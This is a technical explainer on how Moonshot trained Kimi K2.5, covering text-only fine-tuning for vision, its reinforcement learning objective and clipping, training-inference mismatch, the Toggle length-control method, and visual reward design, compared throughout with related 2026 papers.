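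The model still has to recognise when an image calls for such code. After joint training, it can treat a question about a picture like one about a data file, by opening the file and calculating. Moonshot reports that the behaviour extended to locating objects, counting them and reading text in images. It suggests joint training as the likely reason, but doesn't report trying the method on a model with less joint training.

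Zero-vision SFT could make the language model worse at interpreting the vision encoder's vectors. The training data contains no images, so the loss doesn't depend on the encoder or the projector, and neither receives a gradient. The language model's weights do change.

Moonshot's plots of the later reinforcement learning suggest that this didn't happen to any serious degree. The plots start from the model after zero-vision SFT, and their vertical axes begin at about 71% on MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images), 68% on MathVision (mathematics with diagrams), 62% on CharXiv (scientific charts) and 78% on OCRBench (reading text). The model evidently had roughly these scores or better before any reinforcement learning on images. Its MMMU-Pro score was already above the 69.3% Moonshot lists for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B. These tests mostly measure question answering, so they show that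 the model could still interpret images but give little evidence about its use of tools. Moonshot also writes that the model still sometimes ignored images at this point.

### A maze and a pie chart

Moonshot's report includes three examples of K2.5 using code on images. Zero-vision SFT was meant to start this behaviour, but the examples come from the finished model, after reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well the model did it after SFT alone.

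In one, a user uploads a picture of a maze and asks K2.5 to help an ant through it without crossing walls. The model identifies a small bell on the left as the start and the ant on the right as the end. The request suggests the opposite direction, but the shortest path is the same both ways. The model then writes code to convert the picture to black and white, which separates walls from passages. It estimates from its own view of the image that the bell is near pixel (50, 250) and the ant near (980, 450).

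The model then runs a breadth-first search, which marks every open pixel one step from the start, then every pixel two steps away, and so on until it reaches the end, so the first path it finds is the shortest. The path has 3,288 points, and the model draws it on the maze in red. The model uses vision to interpret the picture and code to find a route that would be very hard to trace reliably by eye. The path is guaranteed to be the shortest only in the black-and-white version of the maze. If the conversion had erased a thin wall, the search could have gone through it.

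In the second example, a user asks what percentage of a pie chart is green or blue. K2.5 writes code that sorts the pixels by colour:

| Colour | Pixels | Share of classified pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 26,994 | 45.9% |
| Blue | 13,752 | 23.4% |
| Green | 18,032 | 30.7% |
| Total | 58,778 | 100% |

K2.5 answers 54.1%. The code had counted 61,609 coloured pixels in all but could not assign 2,831 of them to a colour. K2.5 attributes the difference to borders or blurred edges and leaves those pixels out. This is reasonable, but the answer is less exact than it looks. Green and blue would make up 51.6% of the chart if all the unassigned pixels were red, and 56.2% if none were.

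The third example is a spot-the-difference puzzle. A pixel comparison finds 27 regions that differ, many of them overlapping. K2.5 reduces these to eight main differences, then looks at the images again and lists ten in its final answer. The code only locates possible differences, and the model has to judge which ones count.

### Evidence for leaving out images

Moonshot writes that, in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on text and images together gave "much worse performance" on visual tasks that require tools. It doesn't give scores, the number of examples or a description of the visual data, or say whether it compared the models before or after reinforcement learning.

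Moonshot suggests that a lack of good visual data may be the cause. If so, the experiments show only that poor visual examples are worse than none, not that visual examples are harmful in general. Elsewhere, Moonshot writes specifically that visual examples designed by people hurt generalisation.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the idea from K2.5 and ran the closest test of it outside Moonshot in *Mage-VL*, a paper on a small vision-language model. They trained one model on image data and then on visual instructions. They trained another on the same image data mixed with text-only instructions in mathematics and code, with the same number of instruction tokens. Both models then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning on images.

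| Average score | Text instructions, before RL | Text instructions, after RL | Visual instructions, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 61.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Reasoning | 31.6 | 41.3 | 33.4 |
| Reading text and charts | 55.4 | 59.4 | 49.9 |
| Other | 52.0 | 56.9 | 50.5 |
| All 24 tests | 48.4 | 54.3 | 49.0 |

The model with text instructions scored higher on 19 of the 24 tests and reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 4,415 for the other model. Much of its average lead comes from one chart test, where it led by 27.3 points, but without that test it would still lead by about 4.4 points. Its scores before reinforcement learning nearly matched the other model's scores afterwards.

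This is good evidence that visual instructions aren't always necessary, even with far less joint training than K2.5 had, but it is weaker evidence about why. The text instructions were all mathematics and code, so the large gain in reasoning could come from their subject as much as from the absence of images. They were also used in the same training stage as image data, whereas Moonshot describes a fine-tuning stage with text alone. The 24 tests measure question answering, while Moonshot's claim is about using tools.

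Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, looked for a cause inside the model. They measured how much attention the tokens of a user's question pay to the image, compared with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). For token $i$ in one attention head, the score is

$$\text{VAS}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in V} A_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $V$ is the set of visual tokens and $S$ the tokens of the system prompt. They averaged this over all heads, layers and question tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a common starting model, scored below 10, and so did a version fine-tuned on visual reasoning examples. A version fine-tuned on text reasoning scored above 15. Across the models they tested, higher scores went with better visual reasoning.

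Surprisingly, training on text may make a model attend more to images. But different teams trained these models on different amounts and kinds of data, and any of these differences could explain the gap. When Luo and colleagues shifted attention from the system prompt to the image without retraining, scores rose by only 1% to 2%, so attention probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

Their comparison of visual datasets supports Moonshot's explanation more directly. They fine-tuned the same starting model on each of four sets of visual examples. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 49.1 on seven tests. Three published sets lowered the average, to 44.6, 44.8 and 48.1. The fourth set, which they made themselves, raised it to 51.0. To make it, they had one model describe each image in detail, a second reason from the description, and a third add reminders to look back at the picture. The comparison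 didn't include fine-tuning on text alone, so it doesn't show whether that would have done better still.

Yang and colleagues suspect that visual fine-tuning makes a model forget how to reason in text. The Swiss AI Initiative found no such loss when it developed *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model that takes text, images and speech. It fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter version on 3.5 million text conversations and another on a mix of 7.4 million text and multimodal conversations. The mix preserved the average score on 16 text tests, and slightly raised it when the examples included written reasoning. The mixed version kept its advantage in mathematics and reasoning through later reinforcement learning on text. It had trained on more than twice as many tokens, which may explain the gain. These results don't contradict Moonshot's claim, which is about visual tasks, but they make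 it less likely that images in the fine-tuning data are harmful in themselves.

These experiments suggest that zero-vision SFT is a sensible choice for a developer with excellent text data and mediocre visual data, which Moonshot apparently had. They don't show whether adding visual examples as good as the text examples would have made K2.5 better.

### Anthropic's distillation allegation

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. Moonshot did this openly with K2 and K2 Thinking, and the Swiss AI Initiative used Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot model, to write some of the reasoning for *Apertus 1.5*. Disputes arise when the owner of the original model forbids distillation.

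On 23 February 2026, three weeks after the K2.5 report, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. It alleges that Moonshot targeted reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic bases the attribution on request metadata that it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it didn't publish the metadata. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as Anthropic's claim.

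Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and its statement includes no response from Moonshot. Anthropic gives no dates for the exchanges and doesn't name K2.5, so the statement doesn't establish that Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs.

The K2.5 report doesn't settle the question either. It names only Moonshot's own models as sources of SFT responses, and mentions Claude only when comparing test results and citing Anthropic's publications. But it doesn't disclose where the requests came from or what data Moonshot used to train the in-house expert models.

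## The reinforcement learning algorithm and answer length

After fine-tuning, Moonshot trained K2.5 with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same algorithm for text, for images and for teaching the model to direct parallel agents. It also developed a method called Toggle to shorten the model's reasoning, which had become very long in K2 Thinking.

### How one update works

For each problem, the model writes several answers, and each answer receives a reward. If a program can check the answer, the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.75. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight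 answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

With slightly simplified notation, the objective in *Kimi K2.5* is

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{|y_j|} \Big( \text{Clip}(\rho_{j,i}, \alpha, \beta)\,\big(r(x,y_j) - \bar r(x)\big) - \tau\,(\log \rho_{j,i})^2 \Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_{j,i} = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } i \text{ of } y_j \mid x, \text{earlier tokens})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token } i \text{ of } y_j \mid x, \text{earlier tokens})}.$$

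| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $D$ | a problem, and the dataset it comes from; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems |
| $y_j$, $K$ | the $j$-th answer, and the number of answers per problem |
| $\lvert y_j \rvert$, $N$ | the number of tokens in that answer, and in all $K$ answers together |
| $\theta$, $\pi_\theta$ | the current weights, and the probabilities the model assigns with them |
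| $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | the probabilities from the version of the model that wrote the answers |
| $\rho_{j,i}$ | the ratio of new to old probability for one token |
| $r$, $\bar r$ | an answer's reward, and the mean reward of the $K$ answers |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$ | the lower and upper limits for clipping |
| $\tau$ | the strength of the penalty on changes |

If a token's probability rises from 20% to 30%, its ratio is 1.5. The penalty discourages large changes in either direction. It is zero when the ratio is 1, and it is the same whether a token's probability doubles or halves. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct answer also reinforces any mistakes the model made before it recovered.

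The formula clips the ratio, but Moonshot's text says that the limits apply to the logarithm of the ratio and that $\alpha$ is positive. These limits would exclude tokens whose probability hasn't changed, because their log-ratio is zero. Moonshot probably either set the limits on the ratio itself, at values such as 0.5 and 2, or used a negative $\alpha$. Moonshot also writes that the optimizer, MuonClip, minimises this objective, but better answers increase it, so the code presumably minimises its negative. Moonshot doesn't disclose the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\tau$ or $K$.

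### Clipping in PPO and in K2.5

Clipping limits how far a batch of answers can change the model. When a token's ratio leaves the allowed range, the Clip function returns a constant, so the reward no longer produces a gradient for that token. As the formula is written, the penalty still applies and pulls the token's probability back towards its old value.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also clips the ratio, but its rule depends on the advantage $A$. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the PPO objective for language models, which for one token is

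$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{Clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Because PPO takes the smaller of the two values, it blocks only updates that would move the ratio further out of range.

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | too high | no gradient | no gradient |
| Positive | too low | gradient | no gradient |
| Negative | too high | gradient | no gradient |
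| Negative | too low | no gradient | no gradient |

In the case shown in the third row, a few tokens could dominate a batch under PPO. Suppose the software that generated a wrong answer gave one of its tokens a probability of 0.1%, and the software that trains the model gives it 20%. The ratio is 200. With an advantage of −0.75, PPO gives this token a weight of 150 in the update, compared with 0.75 for a token whose ratio is 1. K2.5's rule gives such tokens no weight, but this also discards some useful corrections.

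PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how promising an unfinished answer is. Du and colleagues left this network out of Kimi k1.5, Moonshot's reasoning model from January 2025, because it could discourage a wrong step even when the model would later notice the mistake and recover. They wanted the model to learn this kind of trial and error. K2.5 was also trained without the second network, and each answer's reward was compared only with the mean reward.

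Kimi k1.5 had no token-level clipping, and its penalty squared the log-ratio of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If one token had a log-ratio of 0.5 and another had −0.5, they cancelled out and added nothing to the sum. K2.5 squares each token's log-ratio separately, so it penalises both changes.

### Why training and inference software disagree

A ratio of 200 would be strange if it came only from learning, since each update changes the model only slightly. Differences in software can also affect the ratio. RL systems usually run one copy of the model in an inference engine, such as vLLM, to write answers quickly, and another in a training engine to calculate the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because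 they round numbers differently and add them in a different order.

The order of addition matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Real engines do much of their addition at higher precision, but smaller errors of this kind still accumulate over many layers. In a mixture-of-experts model like K2.5, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert if two experts have almost equal scores for the eighth place.

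Most of these differences are harmless. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in token probabilities, but for a few extreme tokens the difference reached 1.0, which means that one engine was almost certain of a token that the other considered nearly impossible. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ comes from the inference engine, the ratio in K2.5's objective contains both effects:

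$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}}_{\text{learning}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}}}_{\text{software mismatch}}.$$

Clipping the product covers both cases with one rule. Moonshot doesn't say exactly which probabilities it puts in the denominator, but it records the inference engine's probability for every token to correct the mismatch. *QaRL* (2026) describes two other corrections, both of which weight the update by the mismatch ratio. One caps large weights, and the other rejects samples whose weights are too large. K2.5's rule is closer to the second, but it drops individual tokens and keeps the rest of the answer.

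*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* also points out a limit of correcting each token separately. The correction adjusts the probability of the next token given the text so far, but not the probability of having reached that text. After one unlikely token, the rest of an answer may have normal ratios and still be text that the training engine's version of the model would rarely generate.

Moonshot says its clipping is essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The explanation is plausible, and other researchers describe the same problem, but Moonshot doesn't publish a training run without the clipping.

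### Running 100,000 tasks at once

An agent task can take many minutes, and the model spends much of that time waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish. To keep GPUs busy, Moonshot's RL system runs each task independently and manages up to 100,000 at once. While one task waits, the inference engine works on others.

Each task gets an environment from a shared pool, with its own tools and a sandbox where the model can run code in isolation. A separate component judges the result and supplies the reward. Moonshot can combine these parts in different ways, so a new type of task doesn't need an entirely new program. A task can also start other tasks, which Moonshot needed for training with parallel agents.

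The system also supports partial rollouts, a method from Kimi k1.5. If an answer reaches the token limit for one round of training, the system saves it and continues it in a later round, so a few very long answers don't delay the others. The weights may have changed by then, which would mean that an older version of the model wrote the beginning of the answer. This is another reason to limit the influence of tokens with unusual ratios.

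The inference engine passes tokens, not plain text, to the training engine. The same text can correspond to different tokens. The model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while software that converts the text back into tokens might produce a single one. The training engine would then calculate the probability of a token the model never generated. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this problem among the sources of mismatch and also recommends passing tokens.

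Some environments can't work this way. An existing coding agent, for example, may only be able to exchange text with a model through a standard interface. Moonshot built LLM Gateway, a proxy between such a program and the inference engine. The program sends its usual requests, and the gateway keeps the detailed records needed for training.

### Toggle's two phases

Long reasoning improves answers but makes them slower and more expensive. In earlier models, Moonshot found that limiting answer length made reasoning more concise but had a side effect it calls length overfitting. Models trained under rigid limits often couldn't make good use of more tokens later, and kept cutting their reasoning short on hard problems.

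Toggle alternates between two ways of calculating the reward. For training iteration $t$, with a switch every $m$ iterations, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x, y_j) = \begin{cases} r(x,y_j) \cdot I\{\bar r(x) < \lambda \ \text{ or } \ |y_j| \le \text{budget}(x)\} & \text{if } \lfloor t/m \rfloor \text{ is even} \\ r(x,y_j) & \text{if } \lfloor t/m \rfloor \text{ is odd.} \end{cases}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 if it isn't. In the limited phase, a correct answer counts only if it fits the budget, but this applies only to problems the model already solves often enough, with a mean reward of at least $\lambda$. In the unlimited phase, the model can write up to the general maximum length without losing reward.

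Each problem has its own budget, taken from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training:

$$\text{budget}(x) = \text{Percentile}\big(\{|y_j| : r(x,y_j) = 1\},\ \rho_{\text{len}}\big).$$

Suppose the model initially gives six correct answers to a problem, with lengths of 7,000, 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 15,000 tokens. If Moonshot used the 60th percentile ($\rho_{\text{len}} = 60$), the budget would be 10,000 tokens. This budget stays the same for the rest of training.

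Now suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model again gets six of eight answers right, two of them in 12,000 tokens and the other four within the budget. The mean reward is 0.75, so the limited phase enforces the budget.

| Answer | Limited phase: reward (advantage) | Unlimited phase: reward (advantage) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the budget | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (+0.25) | +0.375 |
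| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (+0.25) | −0.125 |
| Wrong | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.75) | −0.625 |

Training discourages the long correct answers as strongly as the wrong ones in the limited phase, but encourages them in the unlimited phase. If only three of the eight answers had been correct, the mean would have been 0.375, below the threshold, so a correct answer of 12,000 tokens would have scored 1 in both phases. The model can therefore use as many tokens as necessary on problems it still often gets wrong.

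A simpler rule that always gives a long correct answer half a mark would produce the same average advantages as those in the table. Alternating can differ from this rule only because the model changes during each phase. For example, the model might find a shorter method while the limit applies, then use the extra tokens for something more useful once it's lifted. Moonshot doesn't compare Toggle with the half-mark rule, so it's unclear whether this happens. It also doesn't disclose $\lambda$, $m$ or the percentile, or explain how it sets a budget for a problem with no correct answers at the start.

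The fixed budget is a clearer improvement on Kimi k1.5's length reward, which depended on the other answers to the same problem. A correct answer received a bonus of 0.5 if it was the shortest in the group and a penalty of 0.5 if it was the longest, so there was always pressure to write less. Du and colleagues found that this reward slowed learning early on, so they added it only after a period of ordinary training. With Toggle, the pressure to write less stops once the answers fit the budget.

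### Evidence on length overfitting

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking. The model's answers became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with little effect on its scores. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, answers also became shorter on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro, and scores fell slightly.

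These results show that Toggle shortens answers, but they provide much less evidence about whether it reduces length overfitting, the problem it was meant to solve. Testing that would require measuring the model's scores at several token limits and comparing Toggle with training under a fixed limit, and Moonshot doesn't report either.

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran the fixed-limit half of this experiment on three small models. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer, then tested it on AIME problems. It scored 34.8 percentage points higher than before training when tested with the same limit, but 30.2 points lower when allowed 64,000 tokens. At the higher limit, the original model used 27,300 tokens on average, and the trained one only 5,000. Adding the word "Wait" to make the trained model continue didn't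 improve its score at 64,000 tokens, so it had not simply learned to stop too early.

They then trained the same model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and changed one part of the method at a time.

| Training | AIME score with 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Standard RL on hard problems | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Same, on easier problems | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| Leaving unfinished answers out of the update | 38.3 | 59.7 |
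| Making the model answer when it reaches the limit | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Strong penalty for moving away from the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |

None of the variants kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the original score at 64,000. With easier problems, few answers reached the limit, and the model lost much less of its ability to use more tokens. This supports Toggle's threshold, which enforces the budget only where the model already does well.

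K2.5's penalty on changes probably offers little protection, despite what the last row might suggest. Zavidnyi and colleagues compared the model with its original version throughout training, whereas K2.5's penalty compares the model with the recent version that wrote the answers. The model can therefore still move far from its starting point in small steps.

They suggest training with several different limits as a promising remedy, but they didn't test it. Toggle is a simple version of that idea, with one limited and one unlimited phase. Their training gave no reward to unfinished answers, while Toggle can withhold the reward even from finished, correct ones. Their models also had only a few billion parameters. Their work is good evidence that length overfitting is real, but it doesn't show whether Toggle prevents it.

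Results from Qwen support Moonshot's finding that shorter reasoning carries over to other subjects. After mathematics training with the 8,000-token limit, Qwen's average answer on GPQA fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560, and its score at 64,000 tokens was only 2.2 points lower.

### How many tokens K2.5 uses

Moonshot also published the average answer length of K2.5 and three other models on seven tests. The table gives scores, with answer lengths in parentheses, in thousands of tokens. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, IMO-AnswerBench has olympiad-level problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and HLE-Text is the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam.

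| Test | Kimi K2.5 | K2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.1 (25) | 94.5 (30) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 95.4 (27) | 89.4 (35) | 97.3 (16) | 92.5 (19) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 91.1 (24) | 89.2 (32) | 94.5 (15) | 90.2 (18) |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 (36) | 78.6 (37) | 83.1 (18) | 78.3 (27) |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.0 (18) | 82.6 (25) | 87.4 (13) | 83.3 (16) |
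| GPQA Diamond | 87.6 (14) | 84.5 (13) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) |
| HLE-Text | 31.5 (24) | 23.9 (29) | 38.4 (13) | 25.1 (21) |

K2.5 scores higher than K2 Thinking on all seven tests and uses about 16% fewer tokens overall. It uses slightly more tokens on GPQA Diamond, but on the other six tests the reduction ranges from 3% on IMO-AnswerBench to 28% on LiveCodeBench. The overall reduction is smaller than the 25% to 30% in the Toggle experiment, but it doesn't isolate Toggle's effect, because K2.5 also had new pretraining, new fine-tuning and much more RL, any of which could have made its answers longer or shorter.

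K2.5 was still wordy compared with its competitors. Gemini 3 Pro used about 42% fewer tokens and scored higher on six of the seven tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 26% fewer but scored lower. These comparisons are rough because each developer divides text into tokens differently.

### Other ways to control length

Researchers tried several alternatives in 2026. *LACONIC* adjusts the strength of the length penalty during training to keep the average answer close to a chosen budget. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* gives the model several problems at once with a shared limit, for example three problems in 5,120 tokens. It has no explicit length penalty, but a model that uses too many tokens on one problem may not finish the others. The paper reports that this works substantially better than explicit length penalties, and that answers stay short when the model later receives one problem at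 a time.

Other methods also consider the model's performance. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that adapts the length penalty to how often the model solves each problem, a more gradual version of Toggle's threshold. With *CARE* (2026), a method for video models, reasoning was at first longer than under ordinary RL and became much shorter later in training.

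All of these methods produce a model with one typical answer length for a given problem. Users may want a quick answer to one question and long reasoning on another, but *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that models didn't reliably stay within even an explicit token limit in the prompt. Developers can instead train a model with an effort setting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in which this setting determines the token budget and every token carries a small penalty. On software tasks, training improved the scores for a given number of tokens and extended the range over which more tokens helped. Moonshot wanted the same result from Toggle.

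Moonshot's report on *Kimi K3* describes RL at several levels of reasoning effort, and the model's launch post announced low- and high-effort modes in addition to the default maximum. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that such settings may reduce length overfitting, because the model learns to apply a limit only when a user asks for it.

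## Reinforcement learning on images and its effect on text

After fine-tuning on text alone, K2.5 could work with images, but not reliably. It sometimes ignored an image even when the question depended on it. Moonshot addressed this with reinforcement learning on visual tasks, and reports that the model's scores on text-only tests also rose.

### Tasks that need the picture

In this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't show whether the model looked at the image. If a geometry problem gives every length in words and also includes a diagram, the model can earn the full reward without the diagram. Training then reinforces the habit of ignoring it. Moonshot therefore used tasks that require the image:

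- locating and counting objects
- reading charts and documents
- mathematics and science problems, filtered to keep those that need the picture

*Kimi K2.5* doesn't explain the filter. One simple method would be to run the model on each problem without the image and discard the problems it solves.

Such a filter matters because a model can improve on visual tests without learning to see better. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on visual questions with the images removed, then tested them with the images. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about half as much as one trained with the images, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly four fifths as much. They recommend training on tasks that the model can learn but can't answer correctly without visual evidence. In scenes more crowded than any in training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained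 on such tasks found the target 87.5% of the time, up from 42.5%.

The kind of task also affects the habits a model learns. *Vero* (2026), a paper on RL for visual reasoning, compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on different tasks. Compared with the average, the version trained on captioning more often described imagined scenes in its reasoning (33% against 19%), and the version trained on charts more often worked through an image region by region (24% against 16%). This is a reason to train on several kinds of visual task.

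### Rewards for partly correct answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer right or wrong, but a box around a cup is usually neither exactly right nor useless. Moonshot scores boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model draws one of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, so

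$$\text{IoU} = \frac{8{,}000}{10{,}000 + 10{,}000 - 8{,}000} \approx 0.67.$$

A picture can contain several objects, so Moonshot combines the matches into an F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and invented ones. It doesn't give the exact formula. The usual one, with IoU in place of an all-or-nothing match, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{sum of the matched IoUs}}{\text{boxes drawn} + \text{objects present}}.$$

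If an image contains three cups and the model draws boxes around two of them, with IoUs of 0.67 and 0.90, the reward is 2 × 1.57 / 5 ≈ 0.63. Adding a third box around an empty part of the table lowers the reward to 0.52. If the third box is instead around the remaining cup, with an IoU of 0.80, the reward rises to 0.79.

Partial credit helps most when the model is still poor at a task. Suppose three attempts at one box have IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If only an IoU above 0.75 counted as correct, all three would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With the IoU as the reward, training encourages the best attempt because it scores above the mean of 0.5, and discourages the worst because it scores below.

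For outlines, a program fills in the model's polygon and calculates its IoU with the correct shape, pixel by pixel. The polygon can have any number of corners, as long as it covers the right area.

Points have no area, so their reward depends on distance. A Gaussian function gives 1 for an exact hit and falls smoothly towards zero:

$$\text{match} = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the correct point and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. Moonshot doesn't disclose $\sigma$. If it were 20 pixels, a miss by 10 pixels would score 0.88 and a miss by 60 only 0.01. When there are several points, the program finds the best overall pairing between the model's points and the correct ones, then calculates an F1 score as it does for boxes.

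For transcribing text in images, the reward is based on edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the transcription, adjusted for length. Reading "INVOICE 2041" as "INVOICE 2047" is one error in 12 characters, which would give a reward of about 0.92. This works well for long documents, but a wrong digit in an invoice number lowers the reward no more than a harmless one-letter misspelling would. For counting, the reward depends on how close the answer is to the correct number, so if there are 12 birds, an answer of 11 gets a higher reward than an answer of 5.

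Moonshot also generated complex visual puzzles and used Kimi K2 to check the answers. K2 processes only text, so it presumably compared each answer with a written solution.

### How far the visual scores rose

Moonshot plots four visual test scores against the amount of computation spent on visual RL. All four rise.

| Test | Range of the plot's vertical axis | Released K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions) | 71% to 76% | 78.5% |
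| MathVision (mathematics) | 68% to 78% | 84.2% |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 62% to 78% | 77.5% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 78% to 92% | 92.3% |

The ranges suggest gains of roughly 5 points on MMMU-Pro, 10 on MathVision and 15 on the other two. The largest gains are in reading charts and text, which Moonshot trained directly with one of its three groups of tasks. The released model scores above the top of the axis on MMMU-Pro and MathVision, so later training probably helped there, although the test settings may also have differed.

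These curves support Moonshot's claim that a model can acquire strong visual skills through RL after fine-tuning on text alone, but they don't show how much of the gain came from better vision. The results of Ye, Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of it could have come from better reasoning or test-taking, especially on MMMU-Pro and MathVision. They also found that long training with real images can weaken a model's use of visual evidence while its test scores stay high. Moonshot could have checked for both effects by training a copy of the model without the images. The horizontal axes are labelled "RL flops" but have no numbers, so the amount of compute behind the improvement is unknown.

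### The gains on text tests

Moonshot tested the model's text skills before and after visual RL to see whether the training had weakened them. The model improved on all three tests that Moonshot reports.

| Test | Before visual RL | After visual RL | Gain | Released K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 84.7 | 86.4 | +1.7 | 87.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 | +2.1 | 87.6 |
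| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 56.7 | 58.9 | +2.2 | 61.0 |

The gain on MMLU-Pro is the smallest of the three but the most reliable, because that benchmark has the most questions. It has about 12,000, so 1.7 points is about 200 more correct answers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and LongBench v2 has 503, so the gains there are about 4 and 11 more correct answers. By the same rough estimate as for Moonshot's early-fusion experiment, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.1 on LongBench v2. Averaging repeated attempts reduces the standard error. Moonshot averaged eight attempts for the released model's GPQA-Diamond score but doesn't say whether it did so here.

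Moonshot also doesn't report how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training. *Staying VIGILant* (2026), a paper on training models to rely more on images, gives a rough idea. Across three random seeds, the scores it reports on MMLU (an older version of MMLU-Pro) and GSM8K (school mathematics) had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. K2.5 is a very different model, but a gain of 1.7 points is probably more than chance.

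It is less clear that the images caused the improvement. Before visual RL, the model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond were almost the same as K2 Thinking's, and further RL of almost any kind might have improved them. Isolating the effect of the images requires a control trained from the same checkpoint with an equal amount of text-only RL, and Moonshot doesn't report one.

Moonshot's explanation is that visual RL improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on questions that involve extracting structured information. It says this made the model less uncertain about text questions that resemble counting or reading an image. This explanation could apply to LongBench v2, where the model has to find information in long documents, but it fits GPQA-Diamond less well. Moonshot also publishes no measurements of calibration. A simpler explanation is that the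 visual training included science problems. A physics problem with a diagram requires physics, so practice on such problems could also help with physics problems in text.

Moonshot reports no decline in language ability. However, its comparison includes no mathematics or programming tests, and other researchers have found losses in mathematics.

### Transfer in other models

The best evidence for Moonshot's claim comes from *MIRROR* (Ye, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which includes a text-only control. The researchers took text-only geometry problems and made a second version of each with the essential information in a diagram. They kept about 2,000 problems that were very hard for their model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in only one of the two versions. They trained separate copies of the model on the text versions, the image versions or both, using GRPO, an RL method that, like K2.5's, compares each answer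 with the model's other answers to the same problem.

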